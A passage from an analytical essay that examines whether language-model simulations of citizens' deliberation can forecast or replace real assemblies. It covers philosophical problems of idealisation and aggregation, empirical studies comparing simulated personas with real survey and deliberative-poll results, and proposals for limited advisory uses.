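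Two of Carlsmith's examples make it harder to avoid choosing an idealisation. In one, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Beforehand, he might regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had opened his eyes. Whether an ideal version of him has read it depends on which description is right, and more facts do not settle that. In the other, a version of Carlsmith with a brain the size of a galaxy wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light off mirrors. Carlsmith can't understand the appeal and is inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead. He knows that he would agree with this other self if he underwent the same changes, but he wonders whether the changes would have corrupted him.

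He considers several ways to pick out the correct idealisation:

- The facts alone might single it out. But even with full information, a person must still decide how much weight to give intuition against theory, or why a calm hour should count for more than a heated one.
- The person's present attitudes might do so. But these may conflict, and she could be wrong about which process to trust.
- Her ideal attitudes might do so. But this is circular, because she must already have been idealised, and a process that brainwashed her could also leave her approving of it.

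David Enoch has argued that people who think idealised desires *make* things valuable have no good reason to idealise them. Cleaning a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, cleaning it could not make it more accurate. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the reason to idealise is that the person should understand what the options would really be like. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone prefers, a tester might vary the order of the flavours and have the person cleanse their palate between tastings. Neither step requires the tester to know beforehand which flavour the person prefers.

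Sobel's reply works for ice cream, because the order of tasting only distorts a preference that already exists. A forecaster could apply the same method to deliberation by averaging over many speaking orders. But an early speaker may help create the preference, and the average would then combine several views the public could have reached, without revealing an underlying one.

Designers of a simulated assembly make more ordinary versions of these choices when they decide whether a survivor's testimony counts as information or as an emotional distraction, and whether simulated citizens should ever lose their tempers. Sætra, who thinks anger can show what someone cares about, would choose different conditions from an organiser who wants calm. Each could call their forecast "what people would conclude", and the model's accuracy would not show which of them was justified in doing so.

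### Three citizens and a reactor

The forecaster might know exactly what every citizen would think, under conditions everyone accepts, and still not know what the group would conclude. For example, three members of the assembly might agree that the country should build the reactor if, and only if, it is safe and its power is needed.

| | Is it safe? | Is its power needed? | Should the country build it? |
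|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Three people can each reason correctly and still hold, by majority vote, that a reactor is safe, that its power is needed, and that the country should not build it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The three reject the reactor if they vote only on whether to build it, but approve it if they vote on safety and need and then draw the conclusion from those results.

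List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing the voting rule does not get rid of the problem. No rule can work for every combination of consistent individual views, give each person's judgement the same weight, treat every proposition in the same way, and always produce group judgements that are complete and consistent.

In the reactor example, two of the three citizens think the reactor is safe, two think its power is needed, and two think the country should not build it. A rule that decides every claim in the same way, based only on how many people accept it, must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group opposes a reactor it considers safe and necessary. If it rejects them, the group supports a reactor it considers neither safe nor necessary. Both results contradict the principle that Ruth, Ben and Carla share.

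The dilemma does not always arise. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that a group can avoid it if its members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. Ruth, Ben and Carla cannot be arranged this way. If Carla also came to doubt that the country needed the power, they could stand in the order Ruth, Ben, Carla, and the majority would consistently hold that the reactor is safe, unnecessary and not worth building. Discussion might bring about such a change, but it is not guaranteed to.

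A real group that noticed the conflict could decide what to do about it. Its members might let the votes on safety and need settle the matter, because they have to publish their reasons. They might decide that the final vote matters most, or ask Carla to explain her doubts and then vote again. Any of these would be a further joint decision, about what sort of consistency they owed the public.

An accurate simulation of that particular assembly would include this further decision, but many simulations would leave it out. For example, if a model predicts each citizen's considered view separately and then combines the predictions, there is no meeting in which anyone notices the conflict. The model's designers must choose the rule for combining the predictions, and here that choice determines whether the country gets a reactor. Leike's proposal for simulated minipublics has the same gap, because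 he left the rule open. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* makes a similar point about panels of experts. Each expert can be perfectly logical, and the panel's majority findings can still contradict its recommendation.

### Announcing the forecast

Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Simulated citizens who vote 96 to 54 do so without knowing the forecast, but real citizens who hear it might trust it and join the majority, or resent it and vote the other way. Suiter and colleagues (2020) discuss a related effect, in which learning what an actual minipublic concluded may influence how other voters decide.

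Let f be the percentage of support that the government announces, and g(f) the percentage of citizens who would support the reactor if they deliberated after hearing it. The announcement is accurate only if g(f) = f. Suppose that 64% would support the reactor without any announcement, and that every point of announced support above 50 adds half a point:

g(f) = 64 + 0.5 × (f − 50)

If the government publicly forecasts 64% support, support rises to 71% and the forecast is wrong. If it forecasts 78%, support rises to 78%. There are therefore two accurate forecasts, 64% for citizens who haven't heard a forecast and 78% for citizens who have heard that figure announced.

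With other reactions, there may be several accurate announcements or none. Suppose 60% would support the reactor after hearing that it would win, and only 40% after hearing that it would lose. The government could accurately announce either figure, and its choice would decide the result. Suppose instead that announcing a win cut support to 45% and announcing a defeat raised it to 55%. Then whichever result the government announced, people's reaction would produce the opposite one.

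Ministers could keep the forecast secret until they had acted on it. This would preserve its accuracy but prevent the inspection and correction that the authorisation view requires. Secrecy also matters for testing, because a real assembly that has heard the forecast is no longer an independent check on it.

Carlsmith gives another reason why an announcement might not end the argument. He can predict that the egoist novel would change his values, but that doesn't settle whether he should read it or trust the result. Citizens told that six weekends would persuade them to support the reactor could likewise ask what would change their minds. If it was a good argument about safety, they could consider that argument now. If it was exhaustion or an engineer's charm, they would have reason to discount the forecast even though it was true.

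### Ranges, agreement and chance

The most natural response for a forecaster is to report a range of outcomes. A model can rerun a discussion with different timetables, levels of information and voting rules, which no organiser can do with real people. Ministers would learn more from knowing that the reactor wins in 69% of speaking orders than from a single tally, provided they didn't take this to mean that 69% of citizens support it. The range still depends on which variations the forecaster tries, and ministers would still have to decide what to do when the runs produce different results.

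People who use simulated deliberation could act only when the runs agree. Yudkowsky's plan includes a version of this rule, since it relies on wishes that cohere, and Carlsmith thinks agreement is somewhat useful. His possible ideal selves may value very different things, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can safely treat that as a mistake. By the same reasoning, a government could rule out policies that nearly every plausible deliberation rejects, and hold a real assembly when the runs disagree.

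This seems the best use of the idea, but it has drawbacks. If the runs disagree about the reactor and the government waits, the reactor's opponents get what they wanted for as long as the wait lasts. Agreement between runs may also reflect the model's assumptions instead of the public's views, for example if one language model plays every citizen in every run.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealising in small steps, with people at each stage approving the next. People might first imagine themselves safe from urgent dangers, then let those safer selves decide what to improve. This is easier to trust than a leap to a galaxy-sized brain. The reader admits that even simple steps involve value judgements, and that in a group the early steps can change the balance of power.

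Supporters of substitution can also argue that path dependence is a problem for real assemblies. If the decision about the reactor depends on who speaks first, the real assembly's verdict is one random draw from the verdicts it could have reached, and it is hard to see what makes that draw special. A government could use a simulation to draw a verdict with the same probabilities. Juries have a similar problem, since another jury might have acquitted the same defendant.

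Opponents of simulation can again appeal to procedural value, but path dependence does not prove that such value exists. It does take away one of the government's arguments. A government that uses the simulated lottery can tell the losing side only that they might have reached this decision, not that they would have. That is a weaker reason to impose it on them.

### Choosing among acceptable answers

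Carlsmith concludes that finding out what one values is partly a matter of making oneself, and that "your counterfactual self does not bind you". He treats ideal versions of himself as advisers he may consult, but he still chooses whom to trust. He says he hasn't fully worked out the idea, in particular how such a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

If he is right, indeterminacy provides a new argument for the participation view. Suppose that, given the evidence and people's present values, it would be reasonable either to build the reactor or to refuse it. Then there is no fact about which option the citizens would choose. A forecaster who selects an answer anyway is making her own decision and attributing it to them. If the citizens deliberate, they can settle the question themselves, for instance by deciding what risks they are prepared to share.

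The argument doesn't apply to a perfect forecast if all the details are fixed, because there is then only one result and the forecaster has nothing to choose. Another limit is that it moves from one person's life to a country's policy. When Carlsmith decides which of his possible selves to trust, he decides only for himself, but 96 members of an assembly would decide what risks to take on behalf of the 54 who disagree and everyone who wasn't there.

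Not every open question requires a public decision about who people want to be. If two sites for a bus depot are equally acceptable after everyone has heard the arguments, residents might be happy for an official to toss a coin, and they would lose little if a simulation chose instead. But if some residents believe a proposed reactor could force their grandchildren out of their homes, telling them that it was reasonable either to build it or not would not explain why someone else got to choose.

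## How closely simulated deliberations match real ones

A forecaster who has chosen the members, timetable and voting rule still needs a model that responds as those members would. The perfect forecast case assumes such a model. Researchers have compared actual models with national surveys, small-group discussions and a national deliberative poll. The models do best when they have a lot of information about what particular people already think, and they are much worse at predicting how a discussion will affect those people.

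Suppose Nina, one of the assembly's 150 members, opposes a new reactor. A model might predict her answer on the first morning from her age, her party and things she has said before. To predict that she will change her mind on the fourth weekend, it would need information about how she reacts to a particular engineer. Predicting the assembly's vote is a different task, because errors about individual members can cancel out.

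### Predicting what people already think

Jang and colleagues first tested the starting opinions of their 640 Korean personas. They asked the personas eight policy questions from two national surveys and compared the answers with those of real respondents in the same demographic groups. With GPT-6-sol, their main model, the average gap was 29 percentage points. Nearly every persona preferred flexible working for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of personas preferred tax breaks for families to cash support, compared with 56% of real respondents.

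The personas were wrong about as often as they were right about which groups were more favourable than others. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. They did no better where the real groups were more than five points apart, getting the direction right in 14 cases and wrong in 19.

The personas were also too alike, so an assembly of 150 of them could have far fewer than 150 points of view. When the researchers gave them the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people with the same characteristics.

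Giving the personas more detail than basic demographics made little difference. With no persona, the model's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 41 points across the eight questions. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced the gap to 30 points, and adding a written life story left it at 31. But the life stories described invented people, so they contained no evidence of what any actual Korean thought.

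Interviews with real people help much more. In the current version of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report that simulations based on demographics alone matched people's survey answers 60.4% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Replacing the demographic profile with interviews and other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. With only a random fifth of the interview transcript, the match was 67.1%. The extra material did not help predict how people would divide real money in economic games, where the simulations made choices closer to the most profitable one than people did.

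Better information about individuals also made the whole sample more realistic. Simulated answers based on demographics had 70% of the spread of the real ones, and using interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. In both kinds of simulation, opinions followed ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in the richer ones. An assembly built from these simulations would have too few members who agree with their ideological opponents on some issues, and such members may be important in a real discussion.

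Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people answer when they retake a survey. By this measure, Park and colleagues' best simulations using Opus 5.5 scored about 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5). *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports 88% for another well-known set of digital twins (models of individual people), built from 2,058 Americans' answers to a long series of questionnaires.

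These ratios can make a simulation look more tailored to individuals than it is. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the same group of Americans and compared each person's responses with their digital twin's on 164 outcomes. The twins, which were given more than 500 answers about each person, scored 74.8% on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Random answers scored 62.9%, and the same model with no information about the person scored 73.4%. A model given only the person's demographics scored 74.6%, so the 500-plus answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

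The twins did help a little with telling people apart. The average correlation between people's responses and their twins' was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic version. But the twins' average response to a question was typically about as far from the true average as the average of ten people's responses would be. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Many models had low average error because they predicted something near the typical score for everybody, so the low error did not show that they had captured how individuals differed.

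Park and colleagues' revised study provides the best evidence against this criticism. Its simulations based on demographics agreed more often with a simulation given no information about the person (75%) than with the person (61%). But those based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the no-information simulation (64%). Rich enough information can therefore produce a simulation of a particular person, at least for questions about attitudes.

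*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) reports more encouraging results for groups. Imam gave models the national result for a survey question and asked how particular groups differed from it. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right for 79% to 83% of the differences too large to be sampling noise. A smaller model that Imam had trained on published European statistics got 84%, and a simple statistical model got 77%. Imam founded the company that sells the trained model and has not released the model or named its data sources, so outsiders can't fully check the comparison.

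Jang and colleagues gave their personas no national figure to start from, which may explain part of the contrast. A model may correctly predict that older people are more favourable than younger ones, but not how favourable either group is. A government that wants to simulate an assembly could supply the national figure from an ordinary opinion poll, or ask the members what they think. Predicting how the members' views will change as they deliberate is harder.

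### Changing sides without hearing anyone

The reported results of Jang and colleagues' simulated debates look convincing. Between 35% and 50% of the personas changed sides over the three rounds, and most of the six-person groups, which had started evenly split, ended with a clear majority. Two other language models rated the speeches as respectful and increasingly responsive to one another over the rounds.

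The researchers then ran a control they call a sealed monologue. The same personas spoke three times on the same question, but each saw only its own earlier speeches. The table shows the average number of the six GPT-6-sol personas that ended on one particular side after starting split three to three.

| Question | After a debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
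| Adapt to climate change before switching to renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans before reserving homes for young families | 5.70 | 5.55 |
| Give families tax breaks before cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Punish polluters before relying on voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |

In the environmental debates, the environmentalists won by the same margin when the personas spoke alone and couldn't hear each other, so their arguments can't explain the average result. Someone who read only the debates would conclude that the environmentalists had won the argument. In five of the six models, the average difference between debating and speaking alone was probably less than half a persona per room.

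The other personas had some influence. In individual rooms, the difference between the two conditions was about a third of a persona larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the question about polluters, the only one that had seriously divided the personas beforehand.

The personas' own speeches seem to have mattered more. Asking the question again without any speeches changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the rooms close to evenly split. When one line in the first prompt reminded each persona which side it was on, the share changing sides fell from about half to zero. In a related test on nuclear power, 93% of personas changed sides after reading an opposing argument labelled as their own last statement. With the same argument, the share was 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18%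 when it was attributed to a fellow participant.

An earlier explanation for such movement was that personas drift towards the opinions of the model playing them. Jang and colleagues credit this finding to Taubenfeld and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that simulated partisans did so whatever their persona. The newer rooms also drifted, and on six of seven questions they ended in nearly the same place whether all six personas had started in favour, all six against, or three on each side.

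However, the rooms sometimes drifted away from what the model chose without a persona. GPT-6-sol on its own put adaptation to climate change first only 1% of the time, yet the evenly split rooms ended almost unanimously in favour of it. They moved towards the side that most of the personas had favoured in the survey. Changing the personas can therefore change where a debate ends, but the result may still bear little relation to public opinion. On five of the seven questions, the public's actual split fell outside the range of the rooms' final splits.

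The similar endpoints confirm that personas can change sides without another persona persuading them. People also change their minds by thinking alone, and Goodin's proposal for "deliberation within" relies on this. Jang and colleagues had no group of Koreans who spent the same time writing down their own thoughts, so the similar endpoints don't prove that personas differ from people in this respect.

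### The nuclear poll

Jang and colleagues compared a simulated deliberation with a real one, South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori reactors. They built 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one person who had answered the first survey. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, and debated in 83 groups of six. The table shows what share of those who chose a side supported finishing the reactors.

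| | Before information | After information | After debate | After speaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
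| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel recommended finishing the reactors, so a government that relied on any of the simulations would have made the opposite decision. The simulations underestimated final support for finishing the reactors by 10 to 29 points. Assuming that deliberation would change nothing would have produced an error of about two points.

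That comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because assuming no change happened to work well for this poll. About 36% of the panel was undecided in the first survey and only 3% at the end, so many people formed a view during the process. They split between the two sides in much the same proportion as those who had already decided, which is why the percentages understate how much the panel changed.

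Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models ranked them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. They did far better than in the main survey test, perhaps because these agents' profiles included a political party. But the average error within groups was still 10 to 32 points, depending on the model.

The poll took place in 2017, so the models could have learned its result in training. All six gave the right recommendation when the researchers asked them directly, but their agents reached the wrong one. Replacing the reactors' name with an invented one and altering a few place names brought no model more than two points closer to the real result. These changes lowered GPT-6-luna's final figure from 45.0% to 18.7%.

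The test has several limits. Five facts about a person are little to go on when predicting how they would weigh earthquakes against electricity bills. The agents spoke three times, in a few sentences, while the panel had three days with experts, moderators and question sessions. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, the extra working many models can do before answering, and at least three of the models were smaller, cheaper members of their families. The test also covered only one poll. The results are strong evidence against simulating a deliberation this way, but weaker evidence about what a better model with more information could do.

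### Measuring whether a group reasons together

To measure meta-consensus, the shared understanding that a vote count can't show, Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Before and after deliberating, each member rates a list of statements about the issue, usually 20 to 40 of them, and ranks a few policies. For every pair of members, researchers then calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their policy rankings are. The index is

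DRI = 1 − (2 / n) × Σ |c − p|

where n is the number of pairs and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. For each pair, c is the rank correlation between their ratings of the statements and p is the rank correlation between their policy rankings. Each correlation is 1 if two people put things in the same order, 0 if their orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The index is highest, at 1, when every pair agree about policies exactly as much as they agree about the statements.

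Suppose Nina and Omar are the only members, so there is one pair.

| | Similarity on statements (c) | Similarity on policies (p) | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberating | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 |
| After, if Omar changes his policy ranking | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |
| After, if Omar changes his view of the issue | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

At the start, Nina and Omar have similar concerns but want unrelated policies, so at least one of them may have misjudged what the policies would do. Omar might discover that his favourite policy doesn't serve his concerns, and move closer to Nina's ranking. Or he might realise that he cares less about safety than he had thought. They would then still disagree about policy as much as before, but the disagreement would reflect a difference in their concerns. The index rises by the same amount in both cases because it measures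 consistency rather than agreement.

Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with five agents each. In a third of the runs, the agents answered the survey twice with no discussion in between, to show how much the scores changed without one. In another third, the agents held a discussion after a short instruction to deliberate, and in the final third they did so after detailed advice on deliberating well. The models came from five leading families of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which their developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

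The agents' discussions scored well for courtesy and argument, with an automatic rating of 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But with detailed advice, the index rose by only 0.029, about 30% of the 0.099 rise in the human assemblies. Even that gain is uncertain, because with so few topics the range of plausible values includes zero. The short instruction produced no reliable gain.

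The results also varied by topic. The index rose most, by about 0.24, on a local question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. It fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala. Flechtner concludes that the agents do better on practical questions than on disagreements about values. With only 12 topics, the evidence is only suggestive, but it is worrying for governments, which tend to call assemblies on questions that ordinary politics has failed to settle.

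The agents' initial views also differed much less than people's. Flechtner found that the average distance between members' survey answers before discussion was 18.8 for people and about 6.5 for agents. Mixing models from different families raised the agents' figure only to about 9.5. Discussion reduced the distance by 1.2 for people and increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 for agents. The agents' divergence was small, and they had little room to converge because they started out nearly identical.

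In the main runs, every agent in a group had the same instructions, so Flechtner also ran a pilot with personas. He sorted real assembly members into five clusters by their opinions, wrote a description of each cluster's outlook, and gave each agent a different description. The distance between agents rose to 27.7, well above the human level. This was partly because every cluster got one agent regardless of its size, so on one topic a cluster of one person had the same weight as a cluster of 14.

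The added variety did not make the agents deliberate as people had. In the human assemblies, agreement grew on the issue and grew even more on policy. The personas came to agree more on the issue but not on policy, and their index did not rise. Flechtner suggests that the personas were adjusting their views of the issue to fit the policies they preferred. This is doubtful, because that adjustment should have made their views more consistent and raised the index.

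The instructions may be a simpler explanation. They required each persona to "adopt this viewpoint consistently" in the discussion and the surveys, which discourages the changes of mind that the pilot was meant to detect. The pilot also covered only 60 deliberations, three topics and two models. It shows that adding disagreement to the prompts is not enough, but it provides little evidence about why.

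### Agreeing too easily

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used language-model agents to replay 100 human discussions of a well-known logic puzzle. In the puzzle, people see four cards and decide which ones they must turn over to test a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other". Each agent started with the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. Knowing these initial answers lets researchers examine a group's conclusion more closely.

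Of the 45 human groups in which every person spoke, 51% ended with everyone giving the same answer, compared with 85% for the agents, and 96% when Shao turned on the model's reasoning. The comparison is harder because about a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always did. But the gap was nearly the same when Shao used only the answers that people had submitted.

The agents could agree and still be wrong. Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so the model could not rely on having seen the usual solution. With reasoning on, the groups still agreed 99% of the time, but the share agreeing on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%. This is some reason to doubt that turning reasoning on would have fixed the nuclear simulation, though a logic puzzle has a correct answer and a decision about a reactor may not.

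Shao's agents also influenced one another more than Jang and colleagues' did. With reasoning off, 87% of groups reached agreement when agents could see each other's messages, compared with 31% when they could not. With reasoning on, the rates were closer, at 100% and 91%. How much agents influence one another therefore seems to depend on the task, the model and its settings.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful data on political and social questions. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Everyone privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged short posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then rated their opinion again. The researchers then gave agents the participants' demographics, initial opinions and first posts, and had the agents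 continue the discussion. The agents' opinions converged much more than the people's did.

Chuang and colleagues then trained three small models on the human conversations. The trained models converged less and behaved more like the human groups, both when simulating people left out of the training data and when discussing new topics. They still did not accurately reproduce how opinions changed. Even so, the results are good evidence that developers can partly correct excessive agreement by training models on records of real discussions, as Leike proposed. The sessions lasted less than half an hour, so nobody knows whether the improvement would carry over to a deliberation held over six weekends.

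### What better models might fix

Wrong starting opinions are the easiest failure to deal with, because organisers can ask the members directly. But giving agents these opinions can make them too reluctant to change sides. In Jang and colleagues' nuclear test, telling the agents which side their real respondents had taken in the first survey moved the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because agents took the side they were told. Among agents whose own answer after reading the summaries had differed from the assigned side, 88% to 100% ended on the assigned side.

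Richer information should make simulated people less alike. Interviews and surveys closed about half of the gaps between Park and colleagues' demographic simulations and the real sample, and training an open model on other participants' answers closed about 69%. Habermolt's agents also wrote more distinctive opinions after interviewing their users on the topic. A stronger model alone won't necessarily help. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much older model, hardly narrowed the spread of people's answers when given only demographics, while Opus 5.5 narrowed it considerably.

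None of these studies gives a leading model long interviews with the members of an assembly and then compares its forecast with the members' actual conclusions. Such a test might produce much better results than the nuclear simulation did. The test would also need records of how people respond to arguments, because an interview about someone's life and opinions may not reveal whether they give way under pressure or enjoy holding out.

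Some of the missing information will not exist when the forecaster needs it. For example, an expert may fall ill, or a quiet member may tell a story on the third weekend that changes the discussion. A model could estimate how likely such events are and give a range of outcomes. To be more precise about a particular assembly, it would need to predict the events themselves, which none of the studies above attempts.

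### What would count as a convincing test

For a fair test, the forecaster should deposit the forecast and scoring rules with an independent party before the assembly meets, so that nobody can choose the most successful model afterwards. Imam has done something similar with a forecast of how passengers will respond to a planned metro closure in a European city, publishing a digital fingerprint that would expose any later changes. Forecasting future events also ensures that the model hasn't seen the outcome in training.

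The test should track individuals as well as the group's overall result. Organisers would need each member's opinions before and after deliberation, and ideally their reasons. They would also need a similar group that did not deliberate, because opinions fluctuate anyway. Park and colleagues' participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers in two weeks without any discussion. A second comparison group, which read the same materials but never met, would show how much of the change came from the meetings.

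The simulation also has to do better than three simpler methods: assuming that nobody changes their mind, using a statistical formula based on earlier assemblies, and running the same model without the discussion, as in the sealed monologue. If it can't, the simulated debate adds no information. Organisers could make the test harder by giving two real assemblies different experts and checking whether the model predicts the difference in their results.

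Real groups vary, so the comparison needs many of them. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which an AI facilitator helped human groups bring out 2.9 more facts out of 30. Even with 70 groups in each condition, the human result was too imprecise to establish that any independent simulation came within less than 1.33 facts of it, almost half the effect. In a simulation of the experiment with Claude Sonnet, the effect was only 1.02 facts. The simulated groups without a facilitator had already brought out more than 27 of the 30 facts, so there was little room for improvement.

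Citizens' assemblies are far more expensive than these small groups, and correctly predicting a few of them would prove little. A model that predicts the majority correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting ten assemblies in a row right, and that chance only falls below 5% at 29 in a row. The assemblies would also have to include close questions and some on which deliberation reversed the majority, since an ordinary poll can predict the others.

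By Leike's estimate of the cost of a minipublic, 29 would cost millions of dollars. Countries could share the cost by using a common format to record the assemblies they already hold, with the members' permission. But a model that passed tests against Irish or Korean assemblies would still need to be tested in other countries, and retested after a few years because both the public and the model would have changed.

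## Using simulations to inform people who still decide

On the advisory view, ministers may read a simulation's forecast as long as they still hold the assembly. That condition is harder to keep when the assembly is expensive or the decision is due soon.

### A simulated discussion about schools

In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose that people who study or organise deliberations use language models to run hypothetical ones. They want these simulations "to support rather than replace human judgment".

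They give an example about mental health in schools, using the older model GPT-4o. Their published prompts take the model through four stages:

1. It invents ten participants with different stakes in the issue, checks whether any important perspective is missing, and revises the list.
2. It splits them into two groups and takes in whatever background information the user supplies.
3. The groups discuss which values are at stake, suggest policies, and weigh the advantages and drawbacks of each. The model reshuffles the groups between these discussions.
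4. Each participant ranks the options.

In the excerpt Rountree and Gastil print from the simulated discussion, a parent worries about children whose families can't afford private therapy, a teacher asks where information about students' mental health would go, and a principal describes students who don't want their parents involved. Rountree and Gastil admit that the conversation is tidier than a real one, and they leave open whether a model can reach good judgements. They did not compare the conversation with a human one, so the example shows that the model can produce relevant considerations, but not that it finds the ones people would raise.

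One proposed use for such simulations is training facilitators, who keep a group discussion fair and on topic. A trainee watches a simulated discussion, interrupts when she thinks it necessary, and sees how the participants react. Afterwards, the simulated participants fill in a survey about her, and she can try again with the same group or go over the session with an experienced facilitator.

Training with a simulated group fits easily with the advisory view. If the group is unrealistic, the trainee has wasted some time, but no citizen has lost a say. The trainee might still pick up bad habits. Rountree and Gastil cite early research in which people swore more at chatbots than at other people and made less effort to clear up misunderstandings.

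### Seventy-two hours

Their second proposed use is consultation in an emergency. They imagine a public health official in New Zealand who has tested prompts about the country's people and politics before any emergency. When the World Health Organization warns of a new virus, the official adds the details and within minutes has a simulated deliberation on quarantine, travel and vaccination. The model drafts a five-page summary, the official spends an hour editing it, and communities willing to respond at short notice comment on it within the first 72 hours.

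In this plan, the communities can object and the official still makes the decision, but the model picks out the main points of contention before anyone comments. People with three days to reply may correct what the model wrote without noticing what it left out. If nobody replies, the model's account of public opinion will be the only one in the official's file.

Whether the simulation has replaced human judgement depends partly on what the official would have done without it. If she would have consulted nobody, the summary gives her more to think about and gives some communities a chance to respond. If she would have spent the three days phoning Māori leaders, doctors and airport staff, the simulation has replaced those conversations, even though she still signs the order.

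Elsewhere in the essay, Rountree and Gastil say that AI should not replace engaging real people, and they describe full substitution as one of the shortcuts that Lafont opposes. Yet they also suggest using simulations in place of advisory minipublics, so that local governments and universities with little money can have some of the benefits. The reason to hold a minipublic is to find out what citizens think after studying a question, and in a simulation no citizens have studied it. This objection applies even though an advisory minipublic decides nothing and officials would exercise their own judgement either way. The suggestion is easier to accept for a council that could never have afforded a minipublic, which is also the case where Leike's proposal was most persuasive.

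### Arguments that people can check for themselves

Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens reflected Korean public opinion poorly, but they produced a variety of arguments. The researchers report that the agents nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over three rounds, and that most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues therefore leave open a smaller role for simulated debates in bringing out arguments and perspectives for people to inspect. An assembly on a nuclear reactor could receive a list of these arguments on its first morning, with no prediction of how anyone would vote.

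They could not test this use, because the surveys and the deliberative poll they relied on recorded people's opinions but not the arguments behind them. A test would need records of what people said. If a real assembly made 40 distinct arguments about the reactor and a model had produced 30 of them beforehand, that would be a good score unless the ten it missed all came from people who live beside the site. Rountree and Gastil suggest a similar check, in which researchers interview a wide range of people and look for major gaps in the model's output.

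The test should also include a simpler method, such as asking a model for the 20 best arguments on each side. This might be as useful as staging a debate, and the list would be much easier to read. When Jang and colleagues' agents spoke alone, two other models rated their speeches at least as highly for justification, respect and concern for the common good as when they debated. Jang and colleagues recognise that long transcripts are a problem, and propose visual summaries that show the agents' positions and reasons, let readers trace how a view developed, and compare runs under different conditions.

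Simulated arguments can help citizens because an argument's force doesn't depend on who made it. If one is that a reactor needs cooling water and the river runs low in August, citizens can look up the river's flow. Testimony, however, does depend on who gives it. In the discussion about schools, a simulated counsellor said that students in crisis wait weeks for an appointment and that this happens every day. This would be evidence if a real counsellor said it, but the simulated one has no experience to draw on. Organisers who show citizens simulated speeches should remove claims of personal experience or check them against real records. They should also remove any suggestion of how many people hold a view, because readers can't judge that from the text.

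### Tools and agents

Flechtner would allow language models to summarise information, translate, handle logistics, help moderators deal with rule-breaking, and prompt individuals to consider something they have overlooked. In these roles the model is a tool, because people still decide what counts as a good reason. It becomes what he calls an "epistemic agent" when people treat its contributions as positions that already carry weight. Flechtner thinks this treatment of current models is unjustified, and lists Rountree and Gastil's proposal among those that assume it is justified.

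That seems fair to their plan for emergency consultation, where an official relies on the model's account of what different groups would care about. It seems less fair to the training exercise, since nobody adopts a policy because a simulated parent recommended it.

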